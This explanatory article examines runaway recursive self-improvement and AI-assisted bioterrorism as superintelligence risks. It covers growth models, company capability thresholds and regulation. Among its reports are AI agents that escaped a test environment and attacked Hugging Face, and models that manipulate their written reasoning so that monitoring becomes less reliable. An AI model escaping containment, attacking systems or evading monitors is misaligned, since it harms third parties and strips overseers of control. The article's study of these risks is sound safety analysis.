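# Runaway self-improvement and AI-enabled bioterrorism as catastrophic risks of superintelligence

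## What the two risks are and where the pairing comes from

Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies are working towards it, and they warn that it could do enormous harm. They often mention two dangers. One is that AI systems will take over improving AI, and that the process will then run faster than people can control. The other is that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon.

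Both risks appear in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, a short policy post published on 6 November 2025. OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. It did not define "catastrophic", and may well have meant something looser than the definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety. Grey and Segerie use the word for widespread harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery, and they call a disaster "existential" if humanity could never recover from it.

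The post divides opinion about AI into two schools of thought. On one view, AI is a "normal technology", comparable to the printing press or the internet. People and institutions will have a chance to adapt as it spreads, and ordinary public policy should be enough. OpenAI put AI of roughly late-2025 ability in this category, and concluded that most developers of such systems should face few new rules and no patchwork of fifty different state laws. On the other view, superintelligence arrives and spreads in ways, and at a speed, that humanity has not seen before, so society could not adapt in the normal way. OpenAI reasoned that typical regulation would not achieve much in that case, and that AI companies would probably have to work closely with the executive branch and with specialist agencies in several countries.

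In this fast-moving scenario, OpenAI wrote that coordination would matter "particularly around areas such as" bioterrorism and self-improving AI. It gave these as examples and did not claim that they are the two worst things AI could do. The passage on normal technology also mentions misuse by "bad actors", but does not single out biology. OpenAI wanted governments to coordinate both on using AI to detect and prevent bioterrorist attacks and on stopping AI from assisting them. In an earlier passage on safety, it raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as systems approach the ability to improve themselves. The post is good evidence of what one leading company worries about, but it does not estimate how likely either danger is or describe how either would unfold.

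OpenAI has since become more definite. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote of a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Pachocki sees no other way to remain at the frontier, so OpenAI steers its own research in that direction, even though the company had asked governments to worry about this risk. Fortune (2026) describes many other AI companies as pursuing the same goal.

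### Good's argument and the terms that grew out of it

The worry about self-improvement dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

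Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, and he opened the paper with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Quotations of the famous passage often leave out its proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the outcome might be "Utopia" or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

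In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument as three claims: AI as intelligent as an average person will exist before long, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after, and AI far beyond that will come soon after that. The last of these would be at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. Chalmers uses Good's reasoning to support the final step. That reasoning assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which a critic may deny, and that each machine in the series does the designing it is capable of. A war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could stop the series at any point.

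None of this determines the pace. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers shorten the time needed to design faster computers. Combining the two could make progress very fast. If two years of work by a machine yields a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and this can go on indefinitely, the next generation takes one year and the one after it six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers acknowledges, but it still allows a very large jump.

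Academics took little notice of Good's paper when it came out. Its later defenders include Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the idea.

Writers today usually distinguish the process Good described, recursive self-improvement, from its possible result. In recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) credits the term to a 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and extends it to both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system.

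*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop of recursive self-improvement may run through a whole research organisation, including AI agents, automated tests, data centres and people. The word "self" can mislead by suggesting a lone program rewriting its own code. Any claim about recursive self-improvement therefore has to state how much people still do, and at which points. A company where AI writes the code while people choose the experiments and judge the results is in a different position from one where AI does all of it. A rising share of AI labour is not enough to establish recursive self-improvement, because the improvements from one round also have to add to the capacity for the next.

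The possible result is an intelligence explosion, a sharp AI-driven acceleration in which years of AI progress take months or less. This definition closely follows *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic (the company that makes the AI model Claude) and the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The loop can exist without an explosion. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, where better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. If each advance is harder to find than the last, progress can slow down even while the loop continues. AI researchers remain divided on whether an explosion is possible at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

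Whether fast self-improvement would be dangerous depends largely on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. People fear a loss of control, in which they can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace this fear to Good and two other founding figures of computing, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. They report that experts disagree widely about the risk. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

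Some definitions combine self-improvement with loss of control. For example, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of laws and policies, counts recursively self-improving systems as one form of loss of control. The two are better kept separate, because whether people could stay in control of AI that improves itself is one of the main points in dispute, and a definition should not assume the answer.

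### How bioterrorism joined the list

Bioterrorism entered the discussion as one of several ways people might abuse AI, without a founding argument like Good's. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers under four headings: malicious use, an AI race between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. Bioterrorism is the first item under malicious use. They reasoned that the chance of an engineered pandemic rises with the number of people who have the skill and access to cause one, and that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. They added that biology favours the attacker, because a disease can spread worldwide before anyone mounts an effective defence. Their argument left open how much AI actually helps would-be attackers.

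That help is called uplift, which means how much better a person does a task with AI than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. An AI system that recites a textbook gives no uplift to somebody who already has the textbook. An uplift study therefore compares people who have AI with people who have, say, only a web browser.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One of these models was ChatGPT Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for users. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that in July OpenAI decided to treat it as highly capable in this field, a level at which the company had promised stronger protection. OpenAI has conceded that its assessments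 rest on assumptions that are hard to test and cannot definitively predict real-world misuse. The safeguards were a precaution and do not prove that a novice with a chatbot could build a weapon.

Safeguards of this kind also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can remove its protections more easily. Together, these problems matter much more for bioterrorism than for most everyday misuse.

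By 2026 the pairing had spread well beyond OpenAI. The survey of middle powers treats loss of control and uplift towards weapons of mass destruction (chemical, radiological and nuclear as well as biological) as the two classes of risk inherent in advanced general-purpose AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed five risks to civilisation, including AI systems with unpredictable or misaligned goals and small groups with biological or cyber weapons. In a later essay, Amodei expected cyberattacks to come first, wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", and thought that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. The pair is thus a selection from longer lists, and cyberattack could reasonably be added to it.

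### Where the danger comes from

In runaway self-improvement, the AI system itself causes the harm, whatever its makers wanted, whereas in bioterrorism a person causes it using an AI that may be working exactly as designed. Grey and Segerie call the first kind of risk misalignment and the second misuse. Bengio and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, classifying loss of control under malfunctions and biological weapons under malicious use.

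This difference affects which remedies work. Obedience to the user offers some protection against a system that goes its own way, but none against a terrorist, who wants an obedient system. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A goal-aligned system tries to accomplish the task it receives, while a value-aligned one also holds to broader principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or someone puts it in an adversarial situation. Only value alignment would give an AI system its own reason to refuse to help a would-be attacker. For malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended measures outside the AI system: better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models and legal liability for developers.

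The line between misuse and misaligned action is not clean. Self-improvement could end badly even if AI systems do just what they are told, because one company or state could use a sudden lead to escape the checks on its power. Chan and colleagues take this outcome as seriously as loss of control. Pachocki expects misuse to blur into misaligned action as well, because an agent that somebody trains and instructs to do harm is likely to go further than its operator intended.

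Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would also bring forward the risk of biological attack, along with the other risks of advanced AI, and would do so unevenly. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make and distribute a vaccine and give it to recipients one at a time. A sudden acceleration of AI research could therefore leave the world less prepared for a biological attack even if every AI system stayed under human control.

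## The companies' view that both dangers are real and manageable

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) are building the kind of system they warn about. They argue that AI could do so much good that giving it up would be a serious loss. They also argue that the dangers come with particular abilities, which a company can test for as they develop. In their view, a company can therefore decide in advance what protection each ability requires, and continue development as long as the protection keeps pace with the abilities.

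The benefits they have in mind are largely scientific and medical. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, including some for diseases that have no treatment yet. Regulators typically spend seven to eight years on a candidate drug, and Amodei fears that the increase would overwhelm them. The essay therefore calls for faster approval of medicines, along with binding rules on AI itself.

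Pachocki also hopes for new therapies and material abundance, but spends most of *An Alien Mind* on why AI is hard to keep safe. Developers build a modern AI system by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times rather than designing each part, and the result is too complex for anyone to describe fully. Pachocki reports that test results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. On this account, AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful, so a company that wants the benefits must also prepare for the danger.

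The companies' preparation centres on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI lists its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the thresholds, to have a plan ready when they did.

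### What the three frameworks ask for

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels for each. High means a model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical means it could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and the framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified what adequate safeguards would be. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

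Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training a model if it lacked the safeguards that the model's abilities required. Version 3.0 considerably weakens that commitment by separating what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models at its lower biological level, Anthropic keeps the protections it introduced in 2025, including filters on dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's files. It also publishes regular reports on the remaining risks.

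The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For AI research ability, the review is also required for large-scale use inside Google. A model that speeds up AI research could cause harm even if it is never released to the public.

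The table paraphrases the levels in these versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's documents and in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's.

| Company and level | AI research | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024 | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats |
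| OpenAI, Critical | Outdoes human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months running | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people |
| Anthropic, lower | No separate level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use known kinds of weapon |
| Anthropic, higher | Fully automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Significantly helps capable groups to make new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 |
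| Google DeepMind | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can fully automate any AI research team at Google at similar cost | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm |

The companies largely agree on biology. OpenAI and Anthropic both set a lower threshold at helping people with modest training make a known weapon, and a higher threshold at helping more skilled people make a new one. These thresholds all concern uplift, in the previous section's sense, except for OpenAI's provision for an AI that does the work alone.

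The companies differ more on AI research. OpenAI's Critical level includes a measure of speed, and Google DeepMind has separate levels for speed and for automation. Anthropic looks at the work of whole research teams, in AI and in other fields where sudden progress could upset international security. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold that depends on speed, because the speed of research becomes clear only after several months.

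The levels do not all trigger the same protections, either. At the High level for self-improvement, OpenAI requires stronger security, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Restrictions on what the model itself might do begin only at the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on an online forum, welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned AI working inside the company, but found that the document contains so little about how sure OpenAI must be of its safeguards that it hardly amounts to a commitment.

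These lists also include dangers other than self-improvement and biology. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have levels for cyberattack. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, and Anthropic adds sabotage by AI systems that people have come to rely on. OpenAI is also studying several dangers for which it has not yet set thresholds, including AI that copies itself without permission, AI that deliberately underperforms in tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons. In 2025 it moved political persuasion out of its framework and into its ordinary usage rules. European law has since led OpenAI to restore some of this in another form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, includes risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control.

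### Where recent models stand

In biology, leading models have reached the lower level but not the higher one. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic (2026) treated the model as able to help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. OpenAI similarly rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as High for biology and chemistry, according to Notebookcheck. These ratings are partly precautionary, as was ChatGPT Agent's in 2025.

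Outsiders have even less information about AI self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, named outside testers for biology and cyberattack but none for self-improvement. It also argues that the term "superhuman research-scientist" is unclear, since computers already outdo scientists at many narrow tasks. These are fair complaints. A company that depends on continued development has an interest in finding that its model is still below the red line, and nobody else had checked the model for self-improvement.

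OpenAI does not think it has reached full self-improvement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote for the company that AI systems are not yet independently driving successive generations of better AI, although they already speed up parts of the research. The statement appeared on 9 September, a few days after the release of Astra.

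Cybersecurity provides the best evidence so far of how a threshold works in practice, because an incident there has raised the question of whether OpenAI's models reached the Critical level. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was then treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cyberattack. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought such an attack should count as Critical and that OpenAI owed the public an explanation if it did not. Another expert suggested that the threshold might require something more severe, such as deep control of a computer's operating system.

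The definition allows both readings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. One successful break-in does not clearly satisfy either condition.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical ability, and changed how it worked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models it meant to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Staff were expected to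 pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after the 7 August decision. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) called Astra its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

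Supporters of the frameworks can point out that OpenAI accepted delays and costs and greatly improved its safeguards, but the improvements came after the attack. Before then, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, because it had considered only some of them high-risk. The case for thresholds depends on tests giving a warning before harm occurs, and here the harm came first. Hugging Face could recover from a break-in, but a similar error about a biological weapon might be far harder to put right.

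### From voluntary promises to binding rules

The companies' leaders no longer claim that promises of this kind are enough. Amodei's two essays of 2026 show this change fairly clearly. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, warned that AI could give people who want to kill at random the skill to make a biological weapon. Amodei argued that such people seldom have this skill now, and that those who have it seldom want to use it. He also thought AI might be only a year or two away from building its own successor without people. He still rejected a halt because he expected other companies and authoritarian states to continue, and instead recommended careful training, research into how models work internally, monitoring, and laws that begin with transparency.

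By June, Amodei wanted more than transparency. Anthropic had supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have addressed the wrong ones. Amodei considers that problem largely over because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities in cyberattack could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

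In the June essay, Amodei proposes regulating AI along the lines of aviation. Outside testers would examine every AI model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse a model's release only if the model presented an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism. He accepts that stricter measures may be necessary if AI later comes to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft.

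Amodei also acknowledges that a company with a fixed list of requirements, Anthropic included, can easily spend 95 per cent of its effort on rules that turn out to matter very little, while discovering that some of the biggest dangers were never on the list. This helps explain why Anthropic keeps revising its policy. It also weakens the promise that made thresholds attractive, which was that a company would settle the rules before it had a reason to bend them.

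OpenAI moved in the same direction. Ten months after the company warned against a patchwork of state laws, Lehane endorsed four more California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. Lehane said a recent jump in AI's abilities had changed the company's mind. One of the bills would require makers of custom DNA to screen their orders. Lehane also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, with shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and decide when development should slow or stop.

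Lehane's proposed rules would apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable systems. Lehane does not want them to become restrictions on open-weight models, which in OpenAI's view compete mostly on cost and control. This focus makes sense for self-improvement, because the leading laboratories have the staff and computers to attempt it. It suits biology less well, because Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. An ability that counts as dangerous in a leading model today will be just as dangerous in a free download later. Thresholds at a handful of companies can delay the spread of such abilities, but people will need other protections afterwards.

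### How faster AI research brings biology forward

Of the companies' statements, Amodei's list of four risks most clearly connects the two dangers. He includes automated research because it "could accelerate these other risks", which include biological weapons. Google DeepMind raises a related concern in its framework, that very fast AI progress could lead to other powerful models being developed or spread unsafely.

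Faster AI research would leave less time to prepare. Suppose that, at the pace of 2024, governments and companies would have two years between the first model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon and the first that can help an expert make a new one. If AI research went five times as fast, the rate in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, that gap would shrink to less than five months. Preparation would not speed up to match, because a legislature would still have to pass a law on DNA orders and vaccines would still face the delays that Chan and colleagues describe.

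Fast research would also strain the frameworks. OpenAI's definition describes a new generation of model arriving roughly every four weeks. The company took about that long to go from its first finding about Astra's cyber ability to the release, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra's research tasks were still on hold because their environments did not meet the new security standard. If testing, safeguarding and releasing each model takes a month, that pace would leave no spare time, even if every test worked.

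The illustration assumes that AI's ability in biology improves at the same rate as its general ability, which may be too simple. Pachocki attributes most progress to larger computers, which tend to improve all of a model's skills, but he also notes that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to score. A computer can check within moments whether a program runs, but much of biology can't be tested that quickly. Automated research might therefore speed up progress in dangerous biological ability less than progress in coding or mathematics. The five months in the example would then be longer, but still less than two years.

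AI could help with defence too. Amodei suggests that reforms to speed up medical approval may also help defend against disease, and many of the AI-designed medicines in the June essay would presumably be useful in a pandemic. The companies hope these advances arrive in time. The frameworks govern when a company may release a model, but they don't ensure that a country has vaccines by then.

### Building stronger AI as a defence against AI

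The hardest question for the companies is why they are automating the research that worries them. Pachocki's best argument for quickly training much more capable models is that the world will need them to defend against other people's AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this reasoning circular because its remedy for powerful AI is even more powerful AI.

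If somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, a defender with better AI may well be safer than one without, so the argument is not quite circular. But it works only if the defender can control its own AI and stronger AI helps defence at least as much as it helps attack. How well these conditions hold depends on the danger.

The companies' view that the dangers are manageable is most plausible for cyberattack. A developer can give its best model to defenders first, and a software fix can reach millions of computers in days. Lehane cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", the limited time before powerful means of attack become widespread. Even here, control is not guaranteed, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company that was developing AI partly for defence.

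The argument is much weaker in biology. Amodei writes in a note to the June essay that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be far worse. A software update cannot protect people from a virus. Better AI may help to design a vaccine or detect an outbreak, but this does not obviously compensate for making weapons easier to produce. Pachocki mentions engineered pathogens only in passing.

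With self-improvement, "defence" mostly means using AI to work out how to align and monitor its successors. Pachocki argues that safety research has always been tied to general progress. For example, researchers could not check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions until models reasoned in writing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* offers some recent support for this view, reporting that Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did and refuses fewer harmless ones.

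Yet Pachocki's own example has begun to weaken the argument. The general progress that let researchers monitor models through their written reasoning is now making that method less reliable for OpenAI, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating what they do write. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the essay, calls the situation with Astra alarming. Pachocki concedes that alignment may not advance fast enough to stay ahead of the models' intelligence, and Kahn quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement.

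On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement. Three days later, Lehane wrote that nobody should pursue the fully autonomous kind until it is safe, and described OpenAI's aim as automated researchers that work under human supervision. The two statements are compatible if people keep making the important decisions. But if supervision gradually comes to mean approving work that nobody has time to understand, supervised self-improvement will be hard to tell apart from the fully autonomous kind from outside the company, and perhaps from inside as well.

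Pachocki writes that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its systems at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Amodei has since called for a slower pace too, in the *We Must Pace the Frontier* essays. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes a step towards such standards by proposing that companies document their safeguards before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these documents as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

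The companies' remaining reason to continue is that they want to stay at the frontier, which has more to do with competition than safety. Each leading company may sincerely believe that it will do more good there than a less careful rival would, but if they all believe this, each keeps going because of the others.

The companies' frameworks reflect this pressure. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, among other conditions. Anthropic's 2026 revision also makes more of the company's conduct depend on what other companies do. Thresholds that can be relaxed when a rival crosses them offer the least protection in a close race, when companies have the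 most reason to neglect safety.

The companies' view that both dangers are real and manageable is probably the best explanation of why they now ask for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI and two of its leaders, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with people's ability to monitor the model. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. It has not yet specified where the first limit should be or what a company would have to do to pass it.

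## The view that self-improvement could run away from human control

The companies' plans depend on people having the time to test each new AI system and the understanding to act on the results. Some researchers fear that recursive self-improvement could take away both, by speeding up AI research until people can no longer follow it and so can't correct the systems doing it. The claims about speed and control each need separate support.

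### How better AI speeds up research

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to a company's workforce for developing AI. The larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

AI could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around ten trillion tokens a day (the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although the true number could be ten times lower or higher.

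This estimate assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's systems. It also does not measure how useful the extra researchers would be. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers as today, which suggests that research labour matters a great deal. But a tenfold increase would not necessarily speed up progress as dramatically, because a company may give some of the extra researchers work that others are already doing.

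The loop can run through software or hardware. Software includes the data, algorithms, code and working methods used in AI research. If an AI system finds a more efficient way to run itself, the company can use the improvement in its research almost immediately. If it designs a better chip, the company usually has to wait years for factories to produce it in quantity. A loop that needs only software could repeat many times before new hardware arrives, which is why Chan and colleagues focus on what might happen if the stock of computers stays roughly the same.

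They calculate that, once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The weak point is the assumption that AI does all the research, because any tasks people still do can hold up the rest. Self-improvement also faces limits on computing power and data.

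### The growth model

Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on how strongly each improvement helps to bring about the next. A simple equation expresses this:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the AI system's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, k is a constant, and the power p is the growth exponent. If p is 1, doubling the capability also doubles the rate of improvement, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, capability still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

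More precisely, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. The table shows the results, in months, if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling | p = 0.7 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Total for ten doublings | 363 | 120 | 40 |

Ten doublings make the system about a thousand times more capable. That takes thirty years if p is 0.7, but little more than three years if p is 1.5. When p is 1.5, any number of doublings takes less than 41 months, so according to the equation, capability becomes infinite by then. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to literally become infinite.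 The equation might describe much of the rise well and then stop applying, just as exponential growth describes an animal population only until it becomes overcrowded.

Ord shows where p comes from by starting with a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers will improve the technology by a smaller percentage each year. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to growth in the population, and with it the supply of researchers.

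AI makes a difference because the technology can now supply the researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that A measures how efficiently it uses computing power. A company with a fixed amount of computing power, C, then has research labour of L = C × A, since AI that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this for L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

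The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. For example, p is 1.5 when λ is 0.9 and β is 0.4. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1.1, p is 0.7, and progress would slow down even with full automation.

Chan and colleagues use the same model but summarise it with the returns to research effort, which they define as r = λ/β, whereas Ord uses r for the growth exponent. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether research accelerates, but they are not interchangeable when calculating how quickly. When λ is 0.9 and β is 0.4, the returns to research effort are 2.25 and the growth exponent is 1.5. Putting 2.25 into the growth equation by mistake would make the doublings add up to about 21 months instead of 41.

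The two numbers happen to be almost equal in Chan and colleagues' illustration, where historical estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 make both about 1.39. This λ is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord's version of the model rules that out by assuming λ is at most 1.

The algebra is sound, but it assumes that L is proportional to A. That assumption is reasonable if all the improvements make AI cheaper to run. If they make it more capable instead, Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable", because even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. The model could also err in the other direction. Ord describes it as an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also spend their time making AI more intelligent.

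It is also unclear what to measure. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially on that measure. The same AI progress could look steady or accelerating depending on the scale, so anyone making a claim about the value of p needs to say what A stands for.

### Why generation time matters

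Ord's main correction is that AI systems improve in steps, because people or AI systems must design, train and deploy each new system before it can contribute to research. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. Most people wouldn't notice steps that short, but in AI research they can last months or years.

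Suppose that each generation takes three months, and that a system with capability A adds A² to it. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the first year. The growth factor rises with each step, so capability eventually outpaces any exponential. But it is still finite on every date, because only a finite number of steps have taken place. In the continuous equation with the same figures (p = 2), capability would become infinite by the end of the first three months.

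A fixed generation time therefore rules out a vertical asymptote, however large the improvements become. Ord proves that for an asymptote to occur, the generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Generations of two years, one year, six months and so on, as in a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, meet the first requirement because they total four years. Generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on would not meet it, because their total grows without limit.

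Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero in practice. An AI agent might redesign the software around it within seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Training a leading model from scratch can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the table's column for p = 1.5, the sixth doubling would take about two months and the tenth about 16 days. To keep that pace, either training would have to become much faster or each new model would have to provide several doublings.

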